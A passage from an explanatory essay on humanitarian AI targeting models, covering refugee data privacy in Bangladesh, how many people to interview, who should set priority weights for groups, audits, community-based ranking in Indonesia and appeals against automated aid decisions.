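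UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* now promises that neither it nor Bangladesh will share refugees' personal details with Myanmar unless UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the person has made an informed decision to go. Within Bangladesh, however, access is widening. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven government bodies that will have access to the data, including the election commission and the passport department. It also warns that refugees who object to having their data processed may lose their registration and aid. The government has already linked the refugee database to its national identity system. Prothom Alo reports that passport officials have used the refugee database to turn away Bangladeshis whose parents registered them for relief as children, and that about 1,000 people have applied to have their names removed.

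A survey that covers a few hundred households and takes no fingerprints is much less dangerous than a register of a whole population. But survey teams may draw their samples from such registers, and they can collect facts that a register lacks, such as who is ill or in debt.

The rule against collecting more personal data than necessary does not forbid over-sampling. Checking how often a model misses poor displaced households is a legitimate purpose, and the example agency needs about 90 interviews with displaced households to do it. But the rule requires a reason for each piece of information collected. To train a model on phone records, a team needs each person's number only until it has linked the interview to the records, and can then delete it. It needs to know who is displaced to compare errors between groups, but it doesn't need an iris scan. Recording less about each person may therefore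 reduce the danger more than interviewing fewer people.

### The harm of staying uncounted

People can also suffer because an agency has no data on them. In 2025 Bangladesh allowed newly arrived Rohingya to enrol, which gave 141,532 people access to food, cooking gas and other basic aid, according to UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026). UNHCR argues in its privacy notice that registration can protect refugees from arrest and forced return, and help it reunite separated children with their families.

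The new arrivals gained so much partly because aid depended on enrolment, which also makes their consent weak. The campaign group Privacy International told The Diplomat that no one should ever lose access to services for refusing to register. Agencies reply that they need reliable records to prevent fraud, which matters more when money is short. That is a reason for some form of registration, but it does not show that agencies also need fingerprints and iris scans.

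The benefits of a training interview go mostly to people other than those interviewed, unlike registration, which gets a family a card for food. In the earlier estimate, few if any of the 800 households that would gain aid would have been interviewed. The benefit to others is a good reason to ask people for an interview, but it does not justify pressuring them, because a single refusal hardly affects the model. If most people in a camp refuse, the model may serve them badly, and the agency should find out what they fear before it sends more interviewers. The case for asking also depends on the extra data improving the model, and sometimes they do not.

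### Ways to reduce the burden

| Method | Fewer interviews? | Less risk of exposure? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser groups | No | Yes | Hides differences within groups |
| Reusing existing data | Yes | No | People may not have agreed to the new use |
| Community-held data | No | Yes, if well protected | Needs money and technical staff |
| Synthetic data | Possibly | Partly | Unreliable for small groups |
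| Stopping when gains are small | Yes | Yes | Gains are hard to measure |

Merging rare categories makes people harder to identify. IHSN, a network that supports household surveys, gives the example of combining "separated" and "divorced". If a camp's file recorded only "disabled" and left out ethnicity, a deaf person's household might share its description with 30 others, but researchers could no longer check whether a model performs poorly for deaf people. In its nutrition survey data, UNHCR kept children's ages in years and months, which nutritionists need, but removed the dates of birth and the survey date, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. An agency can also publish a less detailed copy and tightly restrict access to the full file, which it keeps for testing.

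Reusing data saves respondents the most time, and UNHCR set up a library of survey data partly to prevent duplicate collection. However, each new user could leak the data, and respondents may not have agreed to the new purpose. The passport checks in Bangladesh also reuse existing data.

Communities could hold the data themselves. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham propose shared resources with agreed rules on who contributes, who has access, who benefits and who can object. A refugee organisation could keep the survey file and let developers send it their training code. *Microdata* describes some national statistical institutes that already work this way. Researchers submit scripts, and the institute runs them and checks the results before releasing them. A trained model can retain details from individual records, so the refugee organisation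 would have to check the model before releasing it. UNHCR reports that refugee-led organisations in Bangladesh cannot gain legal recognition, which prevents them from receiving funding or forming partnerships. Community control there would need a change in government policy as well as better software.

*Microdata* calls synthetic data "still difficult to implement", and small groups are the hardest to synthesize because there are few real records to imitate. A synthetic record that copies an unusual household too closely can still expose that household, but if the software smooths away the unusual features, developers still lack the example they needed. Vinck and Pham also object to using language models to simulate a community's answers, because this gives agencies an easy substitute for listening to people who might disagree with them.

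The agency can also stop interviewing when the gains become too small. Suppose the earlier model, which is wrong about 25% of displaced households, was trained on 100 of them, with p at 0.2. At best, the error rate would fall to about 20% with 308 interviews and 17% with 667. If the agency required every further 100 interviews to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point, it would stop at about 335. In practice it would have to estimate the gain from a fitted curve, because test samples are rarely large enough to measure it directly. A simpler safeguard is to agree with the community beforehand on a maximum number of interviews, and to ask again before exceeding it.

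## Who should decide which groups get priority

Letting a community cap its own interviews doesn't give it a say in where it ranks in the sampling plan. Aid agencies and their donors usually list the groups and set the priority weights, but governments, model developers, outside experts and the people affected all have some claim to the job. Different bodies can do different parts of it, because it involves both value judgments, such as how much it matters to miss a poor displaced family, and factual estimates, such as how many such families 100 more interviews would bring into a programme.

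### Aid agencies and donors

Agencies already compare needs across dozens of countries, and they can publish the criteria they use, as the UN did when it narrowed its appeals. In March 2025, after sudden funding cuts, the UN's relief chief asked every country operation to cut back its plans. OCHA's *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025) describes two main criteria. Planners started with people and places at levels 4 (extreme) and 5 (catastrophic) of a five-level severity scale, and they put life-saving work first. The people in most urgent need of help then numbered 114.4 million, or 38% of all those in need.

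OCHA's *The 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* continued the approach. On 7 December 2026 the UN launched its $37 billion appeal for 2027. Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026) reports that a larger share of the response is going to people with the most severe needs. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026) gives the UN's estimate of how many people need help.

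| Appeal | People in need | People targeted | People to help first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, as narrowed in June | 298.9 million | 178.7 million | 114.4 million |
| 2026, at launch | 239 million | 135 million | 87 million |
| 2027, at launch | 234 million | 148 million | Not reported |

Written criteria let outsiders check planners' decisions. If planners dropped a district at level 4, its residents could ask why. But the number of people counted as in need also depends on how planners define need. The UN counted 60 million fewer people in need for 2026 than in mid-2025, and the totals alone don't show how much of that drop came from better conditions. Concern Worldwide, an aid charity, says two years of "boundary setting", with narrower definitions, preceded the 2025 cut. A severity scale also requires data, so a district that nobody has surveyed may lack the evidence for a level 4 rating.

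Donors can ignore the criteria. The 2026 appeal is 45% funded, and 31 million people with severe needs received no aid this year. The World Food Programme wrote on allAfrica (2026) that it plans to help 91 million people in 2027, down from 103 million. Before the cuts, the United States alone paid for 45% of the global appeal, according to OCHA. People in a camp cannot vote donors out, though donors can fairly say that they answer to their taxpayers for the money.

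Spending alone makes it hard to tell whether donors favour some crises over others. UN News (2025) reported that the Occupied Palestinian Territory, Ukraine and Sudan had received almost a quarter of that year's funding, a smaller share than the roughly 29% they make up of the UN's request for 2027. The Palestinian appeal comes to about $1,500 per person, six times the average. War and blocked roads may explain the difference, or politics may, and donors should have to say which. They should also have to explain which surveys they fund, because paying for interviews in one crisis and not in another sets a priority, even if no one records it.

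### Governments

A government has legal authority over the territory, runs the census and will still be there after an agency's project ends. In a democracy, voters can also vote it out. But the government may be the reason a group needs help.

Just before Myanmar's 2014 census began, the government announced that nobody could register as Rohingya, a name it rejects in favour of "Bengali". Enumerators then left households that gave the name. By the official estimate, the census missed 1.09 million people in Rakhine State, about a third of its population. Any sample drawn from that census will miss them too. The UN Population Fund had supported the census, so outside involvement does not guarantee that every group is counted.

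Governments can also shape data that agencies collect for themselves. *Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes GANNET, a tool that uses a language model to summarise crisis reports. It belongs to Data Friendly Space, where Johnson led research on humanitarian AI. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, GANNET took in government propaganda as crisis news because it had no means of telling the two apart. Reviewers at the Myanmar Information Management Unit noticed, and staff removed the propaganda.

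Agencies can't simply bypass governments, because they need permission to work and because ministries may later use the data. A reasonable compromise would let a government argue about how much priority a group gets but not veto the group's inclusion in the data. Members of the group should decide for themselves whether to stay unnamed, which they might prefer given how lists of refugees in Bangladesh have been used.

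### Model developers and outside experts

Developers can estimate what extra interviews would do for each group, which nobody else in the process can. They also make value judgements that look like technical settings. In their deforestation example, Cai and colleagues suggest a performance score that gives a model a points for each real case it detects and takes away b points for each false alarm. For a cash programme, a is the value of paying a poor household and b is the cost of paying one that isn't poor. A model that maximises this score pays every household whose probability of poverty is above

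b / (a + b)

The earlier model trained on a representative sample gave households with small phone top-ups a 52% probability of poverty and all others 24%. If a and b are equal, the threshold is 50% and the programme pays only households with small top-ups. If a developer decides that a is four times b, the threshold falls to 20% and the programme pays everyone, which changes who gets aid far more than most sampling plans would.

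Developers may also have their own reasons for favouring a group. Cai and colleagues mention that a researcher might prioritise a country with stronger regulators because good predictions are more likely to lead to action there. By the same reasoning, an aid agency would favour districts with good roads and warehouses, which is efficient but could leave the neediest places until last.

Outside experts have less at stake and can check the developers' work. Cai and colleagues propose an audit for this purpose. The auditor chooses their own priority weights, calculates the best score that any sample within the same budget could have achieved, and subtracts the score of the sample that the developers collected:

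shortfall = auditor's score for the best possible sample − auditor's score for the actual sample

The four-country example shows how this works. One auditor counts all four countries equally, and another gives country 4 a weight of 1.5. With scores expressed as weighted averages of performance, the shortfalls are:

| Sample | Auditor with equal weights | Auditor who favours country 4 |
|---|---|---|
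| Equal numbers from each country | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| In proportion to land area | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Best for equal weights | 0 | 0.3 |
| Best for a weight of 1.5 on country 4 | 0.2 | 0 |

Cai and colleagues read a large shortfall as a sign that the developers' implied priorities differ from the auditor's, but in this example that reading would be wrong. A researcher who labeled equal numbers of images from every country because they cared equally about each would fall 2.6 points short when judged by an auditor with the same priorities. The researcher's mistake was to spend money on images from the expensive country. Two researchers who disagreed about how much priority to give country 4 would label 500 and 857 images from it, yet each would find almost no shortfall in the other's sample.

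The audit is therefore better at finding waste than at finding a disagreement about values, which an auditor could find only by comparing the results country by country. The auditor also needs learning curves, which are hard to estimate, and priority weights, which expertise can't supply.

### Affected communities

Vinck and Pham argue that a community is just a data provider if outsiders still choose the model, decide how much risk is acceptable, pick the supplier and settle who answers for mistakes. Many agencies would say they already involve communities because they hire local interviewers, hold workshops and ask residents to check the findings. Vinck and Pham consider these steps insufficient because they leave those decisions with outsiders. Local organisations need money and bargaining power as well as an invitation to take part.

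If they are right, who makes the decisions matters more than who is in the sample. The example agency could interview 667 displaced households, far more than their population share, and then set a payment threshold that excludes most of them. Some of the evidence so far supports this view. In Togo, changing which regions supplied the training data barely affected the model's errors, whereas changing a threshold can affect everybody.

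Vinck and Pham also report that, in their own ongoing tests, language models analyse plainly stated needs, such as hunger or shelter, reasonably well. The models do less well when fear, stigma or culture affects how people describe discrimination or danger. Interviewing more people won't fix this if the same model misreads their answers. Someone who knows the context has to be able to reject the model's categories.

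Their article is a short commentary, however, and does not compare programmes with and without local control. Authority matters more than sample composition for many decisions, but a committee needs enough test interviews to use its authority well. If the test data contained only 16 poor displaced families, a committee of displaced people with full power to reject a model still couldn't tell whether the model missed a quarter or a half of all such families.

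The closest experimental evidence comes from Indonesia, where communities received real power over a list of aid recipients. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the government in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces. Each had 54 households on average. The government fixed how many households in each neighbourhood would receive a single payment of about $3, and the team randomly assigned one of three ways to choose them:

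- In 209 neighbourhoods, officials collected 49 facts about each household, such as its roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and a formula predicted its consumption.
- In 214, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest by pinning name cards along a string. The lowest-ranked households got the money.
- In 217, residents did the ranking, but officials then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked households, checking 1.5 times as many as the programme would pay.

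All three methods made many mistakes. Using a poverty line of about $2 a day, they missed 53% of poor households and paid 20% of households above the line. The two methods that involved residents had error rates about three percentage points higher than the formula's, or one or two extra mistakes in a neighbourhood of 54 households, but they did at least as well as the formula among the very poorest. Residents made 60% fewer complaints about the community rankings than about the formula. The rankings also cost less, at $110 per neighbourhood including the value of residents' time, compared with $153 for the formula.

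The team tested the common worry that local leaders would favour their friends. In about half of the neighbourhoods that held meetings, only leaders and others chosen by the neighbourhood head could attend, up to seven people in all. The error rate at these meetings was no higher than at open ones. Meetings were also less likely than the formula to put leaders and their relatives on the list, whatever their income. Tiredness harmed accuracy more than favouritism did. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and residents ranked households more accurately than the formula at the start but less accurately by the end.

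Alatas and colleagues think the lists differed mainly because residents meant something else by "poor". Residents gave more weight to a household's ability to earn, so they ranked widows' households as poorer than their consumption suggested. A model trained on measured consumption uses the government's definition of poverty. Interviewing more people from any group won't change that definition, so whoever chooses the label has more influence here than whoever chooses the sample.

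A payment of $3 may have been too small to be worth stealing, so the finding about leaders might not hold for a year of food aid. Residents of a settled neighbourhood also know each other, unlike people who arrived in a camp last week. On average, only 45% of households attended the meetings. Ranking neighbours is also easier than ranking groups, and nobody in these meetings had to decide whether displaced people should come before settled ones, because the government had already fixed each neighbourhood's share.

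That harder decision is likely to cause rivalry, since settled and displaced people would be competing for the same 2,000 interviews and perhaps for the same aid. If a committee of 20 allotted its seats by population, settled people would have 16 and displaced people one. If each group had the same number of seats, settled people might reject the result. Allotting seats would therefore raise the same dispute as choosing between representative and equal sampling. A committee may find it easier to agree on a general rule, such as giving extra weight to households that have gone a day without food, before anyone has worked out which group would gain from it.

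Any body that sets these priorities can easily overlook people who belong to no organised group. A displaced woman who rents a room in town may have no camp leader or association to speak for her. In Yemen, women made up 24% of the more than 1,100 people humanitarian planners consulted for the 2025 response. Local and national organisations now sit on over 93% of the UN's country-level humanitarian teams, but OCHA acknowledges that these organisations still doubt whether anyone acts on their views. An agency could fill some seats by drawing names at random, but this would still exclude people missing from the sampling frame.

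Emergencies also leave little time to decide. Ragnet proposes local committees with the power to change or reject an AI system, and answers the objection that this is too slow by arguing that systems built without local knowledge exclude people and so do harm. That is a good reason to consult local people, but it doesn't settle who decides in the first week after an earthquake. In 2025 OCHA relied mainly on consultations from earlier plans to avoid rushing new ones. This seems sensible, but it left out the views of people who had fled since then, and asking people what they need doesn't show who they think should go without.

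### Asking people for their priorities

An agency can survey people about how they would weigh one result against another. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* describes a study for GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities. In one question, participants compared saving the life of a five-year-old with doubling one person's consumption for a year. Many objected to putting a price on life. A substantial share chose the life no matter how many people would get cash instead, which raised doubts about whether they would do the same in reality. GiveWell nevertheless used the study, along with other work, to raise the value it places on saving lives, and commissioned new studies in 2025.

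Refusals like these make the answers hard to average. Suppose the example agency asks five people how many errors about settled households they would accept to prevent one error about a displaced household. Their answers are 1, 1, 2, 4 and "any number". The median is 2, but the average is infinite. If the agency discards the last answer, the average is 2, but it leaves out the person who gave displaced households the most weight.

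The result also depends on whom the agency asks. If every settled and remote rural person answered 1 and every displaced person answered 4, a survey that matched the population would produce an average weight of 1.15, while one that counted the three groups equally would produce 2. The agency therefore has to decide how much each group's answers count before it can use a survey to set the weights, and it can't settle that first decision with another survey. Publishing both averages would at least show how much the result depends on that decision.

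### Inferring the priorities a programme already has

Every programme's decisions imply some priorities. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) infer the values that would justify a programme's decisions. They first use machine learning to estimate how much each household gains, then look for the weights on different people and outcomes that best reconcile those gains with the order in which the programme served people.

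Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that gave priority to indigenous households. They found that despite this priority, the programme had in effect given indigenous households a lower weight than others, after allowing for the larger benefit those households got from it.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the programme raises the welfare of an indigenous household by 150 points and of any other household by 100. If it valued both equally, it would give the indigenous household 1.5 times as much priority. If it actually gives 1.2 times as much, the implied weight is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8. The size of the benefit depends on which outcomes count, so someone who values schooling more than food might reach a different weight from the same records. Björkegren and colleagues also cite other research showing that the people who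 gain most from cash are not always the poorest, so a programme can't assume that ranking people by poverty and by benefit gives the same list.

The same reasoning works for a sampling plan. The earlier formula for the best allocation can be run in reverse, starting from the sample and solving for the priority weight that would make it the best one. For displaced households, with settled households at 1, the implied weights are:

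| Learning-curve exponent p | Representative sampling | Multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 | Equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 3.0 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 16 |

(This assumes equal costs, equally difficult groups and a sample meant only for training.)

Representative sampling therefore implies a judgment about whose errors matter more. When p is 0.5, it makes sense only for an agency that counts an error about a displaced household a quarter as much as one about a settled household. Equal sampling implies counting it 16 times as much. Few agencies would accept either weight.

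A team that used representative sampling probably never thought about learning curves, so it would be unfair to infer contempt for displaced people from its choice. Björkegren and colleagues face the same difficulty, because officials can't have weighed benefits that nobody had yet measured. The method is more useful for starting a discussion than for accusing anyone. An agency can show its committee the implied weights and ask whether anyone wants to defend them.

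### Drawing the groups

All these methods need a list of groups, and whoever writes it has already decided much of who gets priority. Mahanta and Johnson describe how GANNET kept merging Gaza and the West Bank, which made conditions in Gaza look less severe than they were and misrepresented needs in the West Bank, although nobody had chosen to favour either place. The team fixed this by reconfiguring the system to report on each governorate, a smaller administrative area. Mahanta and Johnson conclude that the unit of aggregation "determines whose needs become visible".

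Legal status also affects who gets priority. In the UN's 2025 exercise, the regional plans for refugees and migrants took account of status as well as need, while the country plans began with the severity scale. The regional plans gave priority to 27.8 million of 35 million people, or 79%. If the published totals are simple sums of the regional and country figures, the country plans gave priority to about 60%. Refugees and migrants may have been in greater need, but two equally hungry families could also have faced different rules because only one had crossed a border.

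In the example country, an earlier test found that the model missed 40% of poor displaced households, 30% of poor remote rural ones and 20% of poor settled ones. Now suppose the agency splits displaced people by legal status and remote rural people by the sex of the household head. The same test might give:

| Group | Poor households missed |
|---|---|
| Displaced, without legal status | 64% |
| Remote rural, headed by a woman | 50% |
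| Remote rural, headed by a man | 25% |
| Displaced, with legal status | 24% |
| Settled | 20% |

(These figures average out to the earlier ones if 40% of poor displaced households lack legal status and women head 20% of poor remote rural households.)

The split changed the order of priority without changing the model or the families. Displaced families with legal status used to belong to the worst-served group and are now close to the best-served. Remote rural households headed by women have moved well ahead of them in priority.

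The more narrowly groups are defined, the fewer households each one contains. Suppose women head 30% of displaced households, 40% of displaced households lack legal status, 15% include someone with a disability, and these traits are unrelated. Only about six of the 308 displaced households in the equity-weighted sample would have all three, compared with two in a representative sample. These may well be the families in the most trouble, but six households are too few to give a reliable error rate.

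Small groups also produce false alarms. If an agency tested the model on 20 poor households from each of eight groups, and the true miss rate was 25% in every group, the highest measured miss rate would still average nearly 40% by chance. An agency that always sent its next interviewers to the group with the worst result would often be responding to chance rather than a real difference.

Under equal sampling, the number of groups also affects who gets priority. If someone splits displaced people into four groups and leaves the other groups whole, displaced people get 1,333 interviews instead of 667, without any debate about priorities. The agency should therefore publish its list of groups before it sees any results. It could use a few broad groups to set sample sizes, and look for problems in narrower ones through complaints, long conversations and follow-up visits, which can reveal them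 without hundreds of households.

### Contesting and revising the decision

The National's opinion article *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) contrasts two refugees who dealt with automated systems. Razia, in a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, was removed from a food register by mistake. A chatbot passed the problem to a person who could fix it, and she was back on the list within a day. Azmat, an elderly refugee who couldn't update his biometric data, lost his aid and had nobody to turn to.

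Vinck and Pham think an agency should not let AI determine who gets aid without human review and a way to appeal. Reviewers need the authority to reverse a decision, enough knowledge of the system and the local area to recognize when the decision is wrong, and access to the records behind it. People need an appeal process they can use in practice.

Appeals of this kind correct single cases and don't change the sampling plan, but they can provide evidence about it. If most successful appeals come from displaced households, the model is probably failing them. A small number of successful appeals doesn't show that the model is serving them well, because people like Azmat may never manage to appeal, and others may be afraid to. The agency should also visit a random sample of the households it turned down.

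People can challenge the plan itself only if they know what it is. An agency could publish its groups, priority weights and reasons in the languages people speak, and name the body that can change them. Ragnet also calls for regular public audits of how AI systems affect local power. Data Friendly Space offers a modest model for handling the problems these audits find. Its analysts correct single errors by hand before publication, record the ones that recur and pass them to the technical team for a lasting fix.

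Decisions about how to weight groups are much easier to undo than decisions about whom to interview and which groups to record. If a committee decides that errors about displaced households should count twice as much, developers can change the training weights and retrain the model on the same interviews. They can't do this for a group that nobody interviewed, or one that the survey never recorded as separate. When people disagree about whether a group deserves priority, interviewing a small random sample of its members allows the decision to be made later, provided they agree to be recorded. The weights could lapse after each survey round unless the committee votes to renew them, so that people displaced since the last vote get a say.
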